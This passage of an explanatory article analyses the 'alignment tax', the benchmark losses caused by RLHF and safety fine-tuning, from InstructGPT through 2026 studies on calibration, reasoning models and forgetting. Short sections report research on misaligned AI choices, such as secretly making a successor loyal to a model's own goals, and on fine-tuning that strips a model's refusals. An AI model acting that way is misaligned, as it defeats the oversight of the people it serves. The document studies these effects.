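| Benchmark | Few-shot loss under PPO | Recovered | Zero-shot loss under PPO | Recovered |
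|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 17.80 | 101% | 20.62 | 78% |
| QuAC | 9.38 | 117% | 8.03 | 88% |
| French–English | 13.35 | 76% | 14.76 | 69% |
| DROP | 7.49 | 74% | 14.45 | 15% |

On HellaSwag, PPO-ptx recovered the loss and scored 2 to 3 points above GPT-3. This makes sense because PPO-ptx had received extra pre-training. The benchmark tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a text, which is close to what pre-training teaches.

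OpenAI used SQuADv2 and DROP to decide how heavily to weight the pre-training text, which could make recovery on those two benchmarks look better than it would elsewhere. But translation and QuAC recovered about as well, so the remedy evidently wasn't specific to the benchmarks OpenAI used for tuning.

On few-shot DROP, PPO-ptx finished 1.9 points below GPT-3. If the standard error was close to the 1.3 points that Miller found on DROP after grouping its questions by passage, that gap could be due to chance and the recovery could be complete. The zero-shot loss is harder to attribute to chance, because PPO-ptx is still 12 points below GPT-3.

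### DROP with and without examples

Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered GPT-3's score on DROP by almost 12 points when the prompt contained no examples. With four examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 0.6 points higher than GPT-3. Four passages with worked answers can't teach a model to read or do arithmetic, so the SFT model must have kept whatever ability GPT-3 had and lost the tendency to use it in a way that scores points.

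The style of its answers is a plausible cause. The contractors' example answers had a median length of 18 tokens, while DROP answers are often a number or a couple of words. If the model answers the question about age groups with "The 25 to 44 age group had the second most people", it is correct, but its F1 is 0.43 because only three of the eleven words are in the reference answer. The SFT model's zero-shot score is 57% of GPT-3's, and a change of style could produce a drop of that size even if every answer were as accurate as before.

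QuAC offers some support for this explanation. Its prompts contain earlier questions and answers from the same conversation, so even a zero-shot prompt can show the model how long an answer should be. The SFT model's zero-shot score on QuAC did not drop.

A full sentence would be fine for a person reading the answer, but a program written to parse a bare "25 to 44" would fail. Its developer could fix that by adding a few examples to the prompt.

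PPO's losses are harder to dismiss, because they persisted even when the prompt included examples. With four worked passages, the PPO model was still 18 points behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2, and with fifteen sample translations it was 13 points behind on French translation. The model may have lost some ability, or reinforcement learning may have made its style of answering so fixed that examples no longer changed it.

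Here too, there is some evidence that PPO lost points because of the style of its answers. It lost between 7 and 18 points on all five benchmarks where it had to write an answer. On the three where the tester compared the probabilities of possible answers, it lost 3 points on HellaSwag, broke even on SST and gained on RTE. But WSC is evidence against a purely stylistic explanation. OpenAI accepted any answer that contained the right noun, so writing a full sentence would not have lowered the score. PPO's few-shot score still fell, though that may have been chance. The most direct way to find out how much of the loss is due to style would be to read the released outputs for SQuADv2 and DROP.

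### Where the reinforcement learning runs began

The PPO runs didn't start from the SFT model in the tables, so the rows don't show successive stages of one training run, and the difference between SFT and PPO can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI trained that SFT model on the example answers for 16 epochs (passes through the data). For the PPO and PPO-ptx runs, it trained a separate starting model for only 2 epochs, with 10% pre-training text mixed in.

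Even the PPO models had seen some pre-training text during fine-tuning, but none during reinforcement learning. The 10% mixed in at the earlier stage wasn't enough to prevent their losses.

The supervised model that PPO-ptx started from seems to have been much closer to GPT-3 than the SFT model was. At 1.3 billion parameters, the SFT model scored 46.6 on few-shot SQuADv2, far below GPT-3's 58.9, but the PPO-ptx runs that OpenAI tracked at that size started out above GPT-3 on both SQuADv2 and DROP. If the starting model was also much closer to GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did nearly all of PPO's damage on SQuADv2, and subtracting the SFT score would understate that damage.

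### The PPO-ptx objective

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI trained the model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a customer's prompt, $y$ is the response from the model being trained, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that response.

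The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which compares the model in training, $\pi_\phi$, with the supervised model it started from, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, which is a light penalty. Each token in a 50-token response would have to become about 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start for the response to lose one unit of reward. A difference of one unit moves the predicted preference between two responses from an even split to 73 to 27.

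The last term is the addition that turns PPO into PPO-ptx. $z$ is a piece of text drawn at random from GPT-3's pre-training data, and $\log \pi_\phi(z)$ is the log probability that the model gives to it. Raising this is the ordinary pre-training objective. OpenAI set $\gamma$, the weight on this term, to 27.8 for PPO-ptx and to 0 for PPO. (The number doesn't mean that pre-training text counted 27.8 times as much as reward, since the two terms are on different scales.)

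OpenAI computed one update to improve the reward and another to make the pre-training text more probable, then added them together before changing the model's parameters. It used eight pieces of pre-training text for every RL episode, meaning one response to one prompt. A run had 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 different prompts, so each prompt came up around eight times, alongside some two million pieces of pre-training text in total. The added text was a small fraction of GPT-3's original data, as OpenAI's announcement says, but it made up most of the examples in the reinforcement learning stage.

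### What OpenAI changed to test the remedy

OpenAI tested the remedy mostly on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which takes little compute to train repeatedly. It first varied $\gamma$ and reported that values of 20 or more eliminated the regressions on SQuADv2 and DROP. Larger values lowered the scores the reward model gave on held-out prompts, but human ratings hardly depended on the exact value. OpenAI chose 27.8 because it worked reasonably well at all three model sizes.

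"Disappeared" slightly overstates the improvement. In the final results, the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, with $\gamma$ at 27.8, came within 0.5 points of GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2 and within 1.5 on DROP. With no examples in the prompt, it was 6.5 points behind on SQuADv2 and 3 behind on DROP.

OpenAI also tested a simpler remedy, which was to raise the KL penalty. It set $\gamma$ to 0 and tried values of $\beta$ up to 2.0, a hundred times the default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty in these runs measured distance from GPT-3 itself, so the failure can't be due to the penalty keeping the model close to a supervised model that was already damaged. Using the supervised model as the reference gave similar results.

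OpenAI concluded that the pre-training data itself is critical to the repair. The formula suggests why, since the KL penalty applies only to responses the model writes to customers' prompts, few of which involve French or a table of population figures. A model can therefore stay close to its starting point on those prompts and still change on other kinds of text. Pre-training text covers far more subjects and formats, so training on it gives the model direct practice at things customers seldom request.

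OpenAI built the reward model from a model fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including DROP and QuAC, but PPO still lowered the language model's scores on both. During reinforcement learning, the reward model rated only responses to customers' prompts, so its earlier training on DROP did not train the language model on DROP.

The KL penalty still helped when pre-training text was mixed in. Human ratings were best when $\beta$ was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2.

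OpenAI also trained the small PPO-ptx model for twice as long, 512,000 episodes, with three random seeds. Its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and gradually fell slightly below them. So pre-training text slowed the loss without stopping it, and a benchmark score from early in a run may be higher than the finished model's. OpenAI found no benefit from training beyond 256,000 episodes.

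The amount of pre-training text also mattered. With four pieces per episode and the same $\gamma$, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pre-training text during training. With 32 pieces, preliminary results suggested better human ratings, but training took several times as long. Eight was a compromise that doubled the training time compared with plain PPO.

Adding pre-training text also made the results less sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Without it, the smaller models' training broke down whenever OpenAI set the learning rate above about 0.000008.

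### How low is a low tax?

OpenAI calls its results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". The best evidence is that raters in the other test liked PPO-ptx about as much as PPO. The remedy also required little extra computation. If the added text accounted for half the computation used to train the largest PPO-ptx model, it took less than 1% of what OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3.

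Ratings alone can miss a large difference in benchmark scores. PPO and PPO-ptx were 18 points apart on SQuADv2, but raters showed little preference between them. Questions about a supplied text, which SQuADv2 tests, made up only 2.6% of customers' prompts.

The paper reports that PPO-ptx still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. OpenAI was less careful in its announcement, where it claimed that it didn't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic benchmarks. For the largest model, that claim is fair for HellaSwag, RTE and few-shot SQuADv2. But it is hard to reconcile with a loss of 12 points on zero-shot DROP, or with a translation score that was 3 to 5 BLEU points lower in both the zero-shot and few-shot settings.

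Another caveat in the paper is that training on pre-training text may bring back bad behaviour that the text contains. Results on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, give some sign of this. A trained grading model classified 52% of the small PPO model's answers as both true and informative, compared with 29% for the small PPO-ptx model and 19% for GPT-3 of the same size. Human graders rated the small PPO-ptx model slightly below GPT-3. For the largest models, the grading model's figures were 75% for PPO, 69% for PPO-ptx and 25% for GPT-3.

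Two of TruthfulQA's creators, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, pointed out that these automatic scores exaggerated PPO's gains (the paper thanks them in its acknowledgements). Human graders found a small but significant improvement over GPT-3. The results also depended on the prompt. When OpenAI added an instruction to answer carefully, or say "I have no comment" if unsure, the largest PPO-ptx model did worse than PPO with sample questions in the prompt (32% against 59%) and better without them (49% against 38%).

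Toxicity shows no such pattern. When asked to complete sentences respectfully, the largest PPO and PPO-ptx models had nearly the same toxicity score, and both scored below GPT-3. So the concern about relearned behaviour is reasonable, but these results only partly support it. OpenAI suggests filtering toxic material out of the pre-training text before mixing it in, or adding synthetic instructions to it.

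These scores are for the research models. According to a footnote in the announcement, the InstructGPT models that customers received in January 2022 were updated versions, which OpenAI had trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different method. Customers would have had to run the benchmarks again to learn how much fine-tuning had lowered the scores of the model they were using.

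## 2021 to 2026: whether larger models lose less

OpenAI reduced InstructGPT's benchmark losses by changing how it trained the model. Researchers at Anthropic were investigating whether such losses also shrink as models grow. If they do, the alignment tax is a minor concern for developers of the largest models, and experiments on small models overestimate it.

### Small models and a 4,600-word prompt

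In December 2021, Askell and colleagues reported results for seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They aligned the models mainly by giving them a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen sample conversations. Two of the researchers had written the prompt without trying to optimize it.

The HumanEval test used versions of the models that had extra training on Python code. Adding the prompt clearly reduced the number of problems the smaller models solved, but increased it for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The pattern was the same on QuixBugs, another coding test.

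A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the small models hadn't lost the ability to program. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused them. The prompted version also changes the task's wording by having the assistant claim, before it gives its code, that it has already tested it. A large model may write better code after such a claim.

To see what happens when training replaces the prompt, the researchers used a method they call context distillation. A long prompt takes up room in every request and costs computation each time. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt doesn't have the same effect as showing it to the model, though. If a model sees the numbers from 1 to 63 in a prompt, it predicts 64 next. If it has instead been through fine-tuning on that list, it learns to expect lists of numbers, but it doesn't start at 64. Context distillation trains the model to act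 as if it had just read the prompt, with the loss

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. At each position in the text, the loss compares the original model's probabilities for the next token, given the prompt, with the new model's probabilities without it. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the original model gives them 80% and 20% after reading the prompt. If the new model gives them 50% each, the loss is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19. It reaches zero when the new model also gives 80% and 20%.

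Askell and colleagues saved the 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities for its 50 most likely tokens at each position, combined the rest into a 51st option, and trained models of every size to match these probabilities. The small models therefore imitated the largest model's response to the prompt rather than their own. Half of the text came from generic pre-training data and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

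On Lambada, the benchmark the researchers used to measure damage from training, the prompt and context distillation each lowered accuracy slightly, and model size made no significant difference. The 2021 evidence that larger models lose less therefore came from coding tests in which the models were given a prompt.

### Reinforcement learning at different sizes

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) provided better evidence. It also came from Anthropic and used models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, so that training could steer the model away from such replies. Unlike OpenAI, the researchers did not train the models to imitate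 human answers in a separate stage, and they did not mix pre-training text into the reinforcement learning.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports average accuracy over seven benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), Lambada, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, and three sets of school science questions (OpenBookQA, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). Without examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average of the small models, a drop the paper calls a "severe" tax, but raised the average of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With examples, the two large models scored about the same before and after RLHF. They also improved on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, although the human feedback contained hardly any code.

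Bai and colleagues ask whether RLHF compromises the abilities of large models and answer with "an almost-categorical no". That is a fair summary of these scores, but there are reasons not to attribute the result to size alone.

One reason is the choice of benchmarks. Five of Anthropic's seven are multiple-choice. TriviaQA isn't, and it was the only one on which the large models failed to improve. InstructGPT's losses were also concentrated in benchmarks where the model had to write its answer. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter PPO model lost nearly 18 points on SQuADv2, even though it was more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest model.

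The small models were also at a disadvantage because the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, as Bai and colleagues point out in a footnote. The small models therefore learned from comparisons between replies they would seldom have written, and their losses might have been milder if crowdworkers had compared replies from the small models instead. The format of the multiple-choice questions also favoured large models. Listing the options in the prompt raised large models' scores and lowered small models' scores, so some scores rose suddenly at a certain model size.

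The gains seem to come from better use of abilities the model already had. On HumanEval, the 52-billion-parameter model did better after RLHF at every number of attempts tested, from 1 to 100. But the base model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt contained a couple of examples of code. The few-shot benchmark scores also fit this explanation, because RLHF did not raise the average once the base model had examples.

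The paper's experiment with reward models is a cleaner test of size. The researchers trained these models on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and varied how heavily the harmlessness ones counted. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The data were the same and only the weight changed, so the larger model did handle the two competing aims better. However, reward models only score replies, so this result is weak evidence of what happens to translation or arithmetic in a model that writes them.

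### GPT-4: equal exam scores, worse calibration

OpenAI made the comparison on a much more capable model in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from professional and academic exams. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability to pass exams came mainly from pre-training. However, the averages could be equal even if RLHF raised scores on some exams and lowered them on others, and the comparison again used only multiple-choice questions.

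RLHF did damage something that accuracy doesn't measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, the tester sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the formula as

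$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is one of $M$ bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives 300 answers with 60% confidence and gets 171 right, which is 57%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.03. The larger bin counts three times as much, so the ECE is $0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.03$, or 0.0475.

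On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

Accuracy can stay the same through all this because it depends only on which option the model rates most probable. If that option's probability rises from 60% to 95%, the model's answer doesn't change. But suppose a company accepts answers automatically when this probability is above 90% and sends the rest to an employee. It will now accept many answers that the employee used to check.

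A low ECE isn't enough to make confidence useful. A model that gives 25% to each of four options on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) therefore supplements ECE with measures of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It also shows that some of the lost calibration can be recovered by asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. GPT-4's stated confidence was much better calibrated than its token probabilities.

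The problem has persisted since GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that post-training damages calibration even where accuracy improves, and that benchmark scoring is one incentive behind this. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that says when it doesn't know.

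Newer training methods can make overconfidence worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if the answer is correct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models became more overconfident during this training. They were already poorly calibrated before it, and every model in the study had an ECE above 0.3 on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition.

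The training method can affect calibration even when model size stays the same. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning and, from that same starting point, trained it further in three separate runs on the same data. SFT restored its calibration. More reinforcement learning raised its accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without correcting the underlying problem. DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, didn't correct it either.

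### What safety training cost three reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of later safety training on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The study mainly tested s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. That training had made the model much better at hard problems and much more willing to answer harmful questions.

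Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable replies, trying two datasets. In SafeChain, each reply contains a long chain of thought specific to the question. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The table gives, in percent, accuracy on three sets of hard problems and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

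| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it cut average accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse at these problems than Qwen had been before any reasoning training. The drop in accuracy is more than seven standard errors, far too large to be explained by the choice of benchmark problems.

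SafeChain's average loss of 7 points is less certain. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% means 9 right answers instead of 12. Since the average counts all three benchmarks equally, those three problems account for nearly half of the loss. Treating the scores as separate measurements gives the average loss a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the loss is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. The drop on MATH500 is stronger evidence, at 2.2 standard errors, and a paired comparison might give stronger evidence still.

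The researchers also tested two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. Training on DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1 point, perhaps because a larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's chains of thought, so they resembled what the smaller one would write. The other model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points after training on SafeChain and became no safer, giving harmful answers 29.5% of the time before the training and 30.5% after.

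This counts against the idea that safety itself causes the loss. The style of the training data may matter as much as its purpose. A model trained a thousand times on the same six-word thought may also produce less reasoning on mathematics problems. Short reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

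*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. That claim is too strong, and so is the opposite one, "an almost-categorical no." Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and they caution that reinforcement learning might give different results. All three of their reasoning models had 32 billion parameters, so their experiment shows that a model of that size isn't guaranteed a low tax, but it can't show whether the tax falls as models get larger.

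### How a net gain can hide a loss

The measured loss depends on which model is the starting point. Reasoning training raised s1.1-32B's score 22.6 points above Qwen-32B-instruct's, and safety training on SafeChain then lowered it by 7.1. The final model still scored 15.5 points higher than Qwen-32B-instruct, so comparing only those two models would miss the loss.

Developers who train for everything at once can't separate the two effects so easily. For example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses supervised training data with 2.15 million conversations on science, mathematics, general chat, following instructions and safety, of which only 150,000, or 7%, are safety examples. The researchers added multiple-choice questions in chat format, a kind they had already used to familiarize their models with the test format. If benchmark scores rise after training on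 such a mixture, the other 93% could easily have made up for a loss that the safety examples caused.

This can also create a false trend with model size. In the invented example below, alignment data lowers the scores of a small model and a large one by the same amount, but the large model learns more from the rest of the mixture.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before post-training | 40 | 60 |
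| Effect of mathematics, code and practice with test formats | +2 | +10 |
| Effect of alignment data | −5 | −5 |
| Score after post-training | 37 | 65 |
| Net change | −3 | +5 |

A comparison of scores before and after would suggest that the tax disappears in the large model. It is 5 points in both.

Bai and colleagues' results are less exposed to this problem, since they didn't also teach their models mathematics or code. But learning to follow instructions raises zero-shot scores too, and could hide a loss in the same way. Their large models' few-shot scores held steady, and these are better evidence because the examples in the prompt give the base model much of the same help.

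To isolate the tax, a developer has to train two models with the same recipe, one with the alignment data and one without, and compare the results:

$$T_{\text{align}} = S_D(M_{\text{without}}) - S_D(M_{\text{with}})$$

In the invented example, the large model would score 70 without the alignment data and 65 with it. Ideally, the model trained without alignment data gets an equal amount of neutral data instead, so that both receive the same amount of training. Huang and colleagues had no such control. Five passes over 1,000 harmless questions with equally short chains of thought might also have lowered accuracy, in which case the refusals did not cause the drop.

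*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, uses the simpler definition, which compares reasoning scores from just before and just after safety training. This works when the training stage contains only safety data. It fails for a stage like the last one in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its developers wanted that stage to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning, so an unchanged score could reflect a gain and a loss that cancel out.

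### The same recipe with and without alignment text

Tice and colleagues ran a pre-training experiment that came close to the isolating comparison. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one version, they added synthetic text amounting to about 1% of the data, such as news stories, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then gave the models invented situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The version without the added text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with it. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching text, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

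Most of the advantage remained after both versions had the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, they chose the misaligned action 34% and 9% of the time, respectively.

The average score over seven common benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points, which Tice and colleagues call "minimal". The drop is small compared with the change in behaviour, but it probably isn't noise from the choice of questions. If each benchmark had 1,000 questions and the models got around 60% right, a 4-point drop in the average would be nearly five standard errors. Chance in the training itself is harder to rule out, because two runs of the same recipe can end with somewhat different scores and each repeat would take about 20,000 GPU hours.

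The researchers also trained a version on the same amount of synthetic text in which AI systems behave badly. This version is a useful control because, if it lost as many benchmark points as the version trained on text about well-behaved AI systems, the likely cause would be synthetic text in general rather than the lessons about alignment.

Like Huang and colleagues, they tested only one model size, so their result doesn't show whether a larger model would lose less. But they also found that adding the text only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Two versions of a model could therefore share the first 90% of training. That would greatly reduce the compute needed to train such pairs at several sizes and see whether the gap between the versions narrows as size increases.

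## 2023 to 2026: why capabilities drop and how training can preserve them

If a model translates French worse after fine-tuning, it may have lost some of its French, or it may still have the ability but no longer apply it when given the usual prompt. Researchers call both "catastrophic forgetting", although the name fits only the first. Developers need to know which has happened, because a model has to relearn overwritten knowledge from data, whereas a few examples may bring back an ability that is still there. InstructGPT's scores contain hints of both. Adding passages with worked answers to the prompt brought the SFT model back to GPT-3's level on DROP, but left the PPO model far behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2.

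### Is the knowledge gone?

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. They invented 200,000 people, gave each a birthday, a university and four other attributes, and trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it twice. The first round taught the model to answer questions about the same people, which introduced a new format but no new facts. The second used questions about 20,000 people who were not in the earlier training data.

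Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of the second round's 62,500 steps. If this drop meant the knowledge was lost, training would have erased almost everything the model had learned about 100,000 people in the first 0.24% of the round.

To check, the researchers took copies of the model at many points in training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Retraining on one half couldn't supply the answers to the other, so a model that had lost the facts would score near zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. The model from the end of the round scored 11% without retraining and 96% with it, so only about 4 of the roughly 89 points it had lost were due to missing facts.

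Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". They argue that performance depends on both underlying knowledge and "task alignment", meaning the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of task, not its alignment with human intentions.

The recovery test works well for facts, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's. It is less conclusive for skills. If a few practice sentences restore a model's deteriorated French, they may have taught it the French again. A fair test would also give the same practice to a model that never had the skill. If the damaged model improved much faster, that would be good evidence that the skill had survived.

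The same caution applies to another of their experiments, in which they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to zero, and training on ten examples of refusals then raised it to about 99%. This recovery doesn't establish that the original safety training survived, because refusing is a simple behaviour and a model that had just learned to refuse everything would get the same score. It does seem implausible, though, that ten examples could erase the effect of extensive safety training and ten more could rebuild it.

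*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that so little training can break or restore a behaviour because task alignment usually reaches only the first few tokens of an answer.

Zheng and colleagues traced much of the damage to the model's lowest layers, which process the input first. They therefore tried freezing those layers, leaving their parameters unchanged during the second round of training. The table compares freezing with other remedies on the invented people. All the models in the table learned the new task almost perfectly.

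| Remedy | Accuracy on the old questions |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2% |
| Penalty on changing important parameters | 13.5% |
| Practice on old examples that the model made up itself | 18.9% |
| Subtracting part of the early change in the weights | 22.6% |
| Freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% |
| Mixing in 20% of the old data | 76.9% |

Mixing in old data was by far the best remedy, as it had been for InstructGPT. Freezing layers is useful when a developer has no old data, but it limits what the model can learn. On a test of learning corrected facts, freezing six layers lowered the model's success rate from 62% to 51%.

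A newer method leaves the fine-tuned model's weights alone altogether. In *HyperRepair* (2026), one network generates a small side network for each damaged model, which corrects the model's internal signals as it runs. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score in their own specialties. That fits the idea that much of the ability survives, since a small addition has little room to store it, though the side network may supply some of it. (The 93.4% is a share of the base models' score. The share of the loss that the repair recovered would be lower.)

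### The tax grows with the reward

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the loss of capabilities during training. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions using ShareGPT conversations, then applied RLHF with comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. They measured the loss relative to the instruction-tuned model, so their figures exclude any damage from instruction tuning.

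Their main algorithm was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts. The reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the model then trained on those 2,048 responses.

Lin and colleagues used benchmarks similar to OpenAI's: SQuAD and DROP for reading, and French–English translation. They added four sets of multiple-choice questions, which they group as common sense. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common sense scores rose at first and then fell too. A developer who tested only common sense early in training would have reported an improvement and missed the losses in reading and translation.

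Most remedies for the tax have a setting that the developer can vary, such as the strength of a penalty. Each value produces a model whose reward and benchmark score can be plotted as a point on a graph. The Pareto front consists of the points where no other setting improves one quantity without worsening the other. Comparing whole fronts is much fairer than comparing single models, because any remedy will preserve benchmark scores if it is strong enough to stop the model from learning.

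Lin and colleagues drew such fronts for several remedies: stopping early, penalizing changes in the weights, penalizing changes in the model's outputs, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters in place of the full weights. All of these reduced both the tax and the reward. Averaging the weights, a much simpler method, gave a better front than nearly all the others.

### Averaging the old and new weights

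The method takes each weight (parameter) in the model before and after RLHF and mixes the two values:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = a\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

The averaged model is the RLHF model when $a = 1$ and the pre-RLHF model when $a = 0$. Lin and colleagues recommend $a = 0.2$, so a weight that was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after it becomes 0.52. They report that this value reduced the tax without hurting the reward, which is surprising because it moves the weights four-fifths of the way back to their old values. Averaging happens after training, so a developer can try many values of $a$ without training again.

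Their explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features of the input. Each feature is sometimes misleading, and a model that uses more of them is less likely to have many fail together. This helps only where both tasks can use the same features. The researchers expected this mostly in the lowest layers, where a better representation of words is useful for both translation and chat. When they averaged only the lowest third of the 26 layers, reward and benchmark scores both rose. The proof behind the explanation covers a single-layer classifier, so this experiment is better evidence for a model that writes text.

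Since the layers behave differently, Lin and colleagues also gave each part of the model its own ratio:

$$\theta^{[k]}_{\text{avg}} = a_k\,\theta^{[k]}_{\text{after}} + (1-a_k)\,\theta^{[k]}_{\text{before}}$$

Here $k$ numbers the parts of the model, usually three. The ratios $a_k$ should maximize the reward while averaging to the chosen $a$. In practice, the researchers chose the ratios that made about 2,000 high-reward responses from the RLHF model most probable. Dividing the model into six or nine parts worked slightly less well because the extra freedom raised the reward but lowered reading scores.

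They tested the layer-wise version with $a = 0.2$ on two 7-billion-parameter chat models that others had aligned with DPO. The win rate is against GPT-4, which is also the judge.

| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense (accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
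| After averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

The gains in win rate are small. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, even the larger gain is less than one standard error if the two rates are treated as independent. This is still a good result, because the method is meant to recover benchmark scores without lowering the win rate.

Lin and colleagues also tried OpenAI's remedy of mixing in pre-training text. Even with four times as much of it as RLHF data, it beat averaging only on reading and did worse on common sense and translation. They suspect that the sample was too small to cover everything the model had learned. It came to about 1.6 billion tokens out of 1.2 trillion, or 0.13%. (The paper puts the share at 0.03%, which would be right for a sample a quarter of that size.)

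### Why training on a model's own answers can forget less

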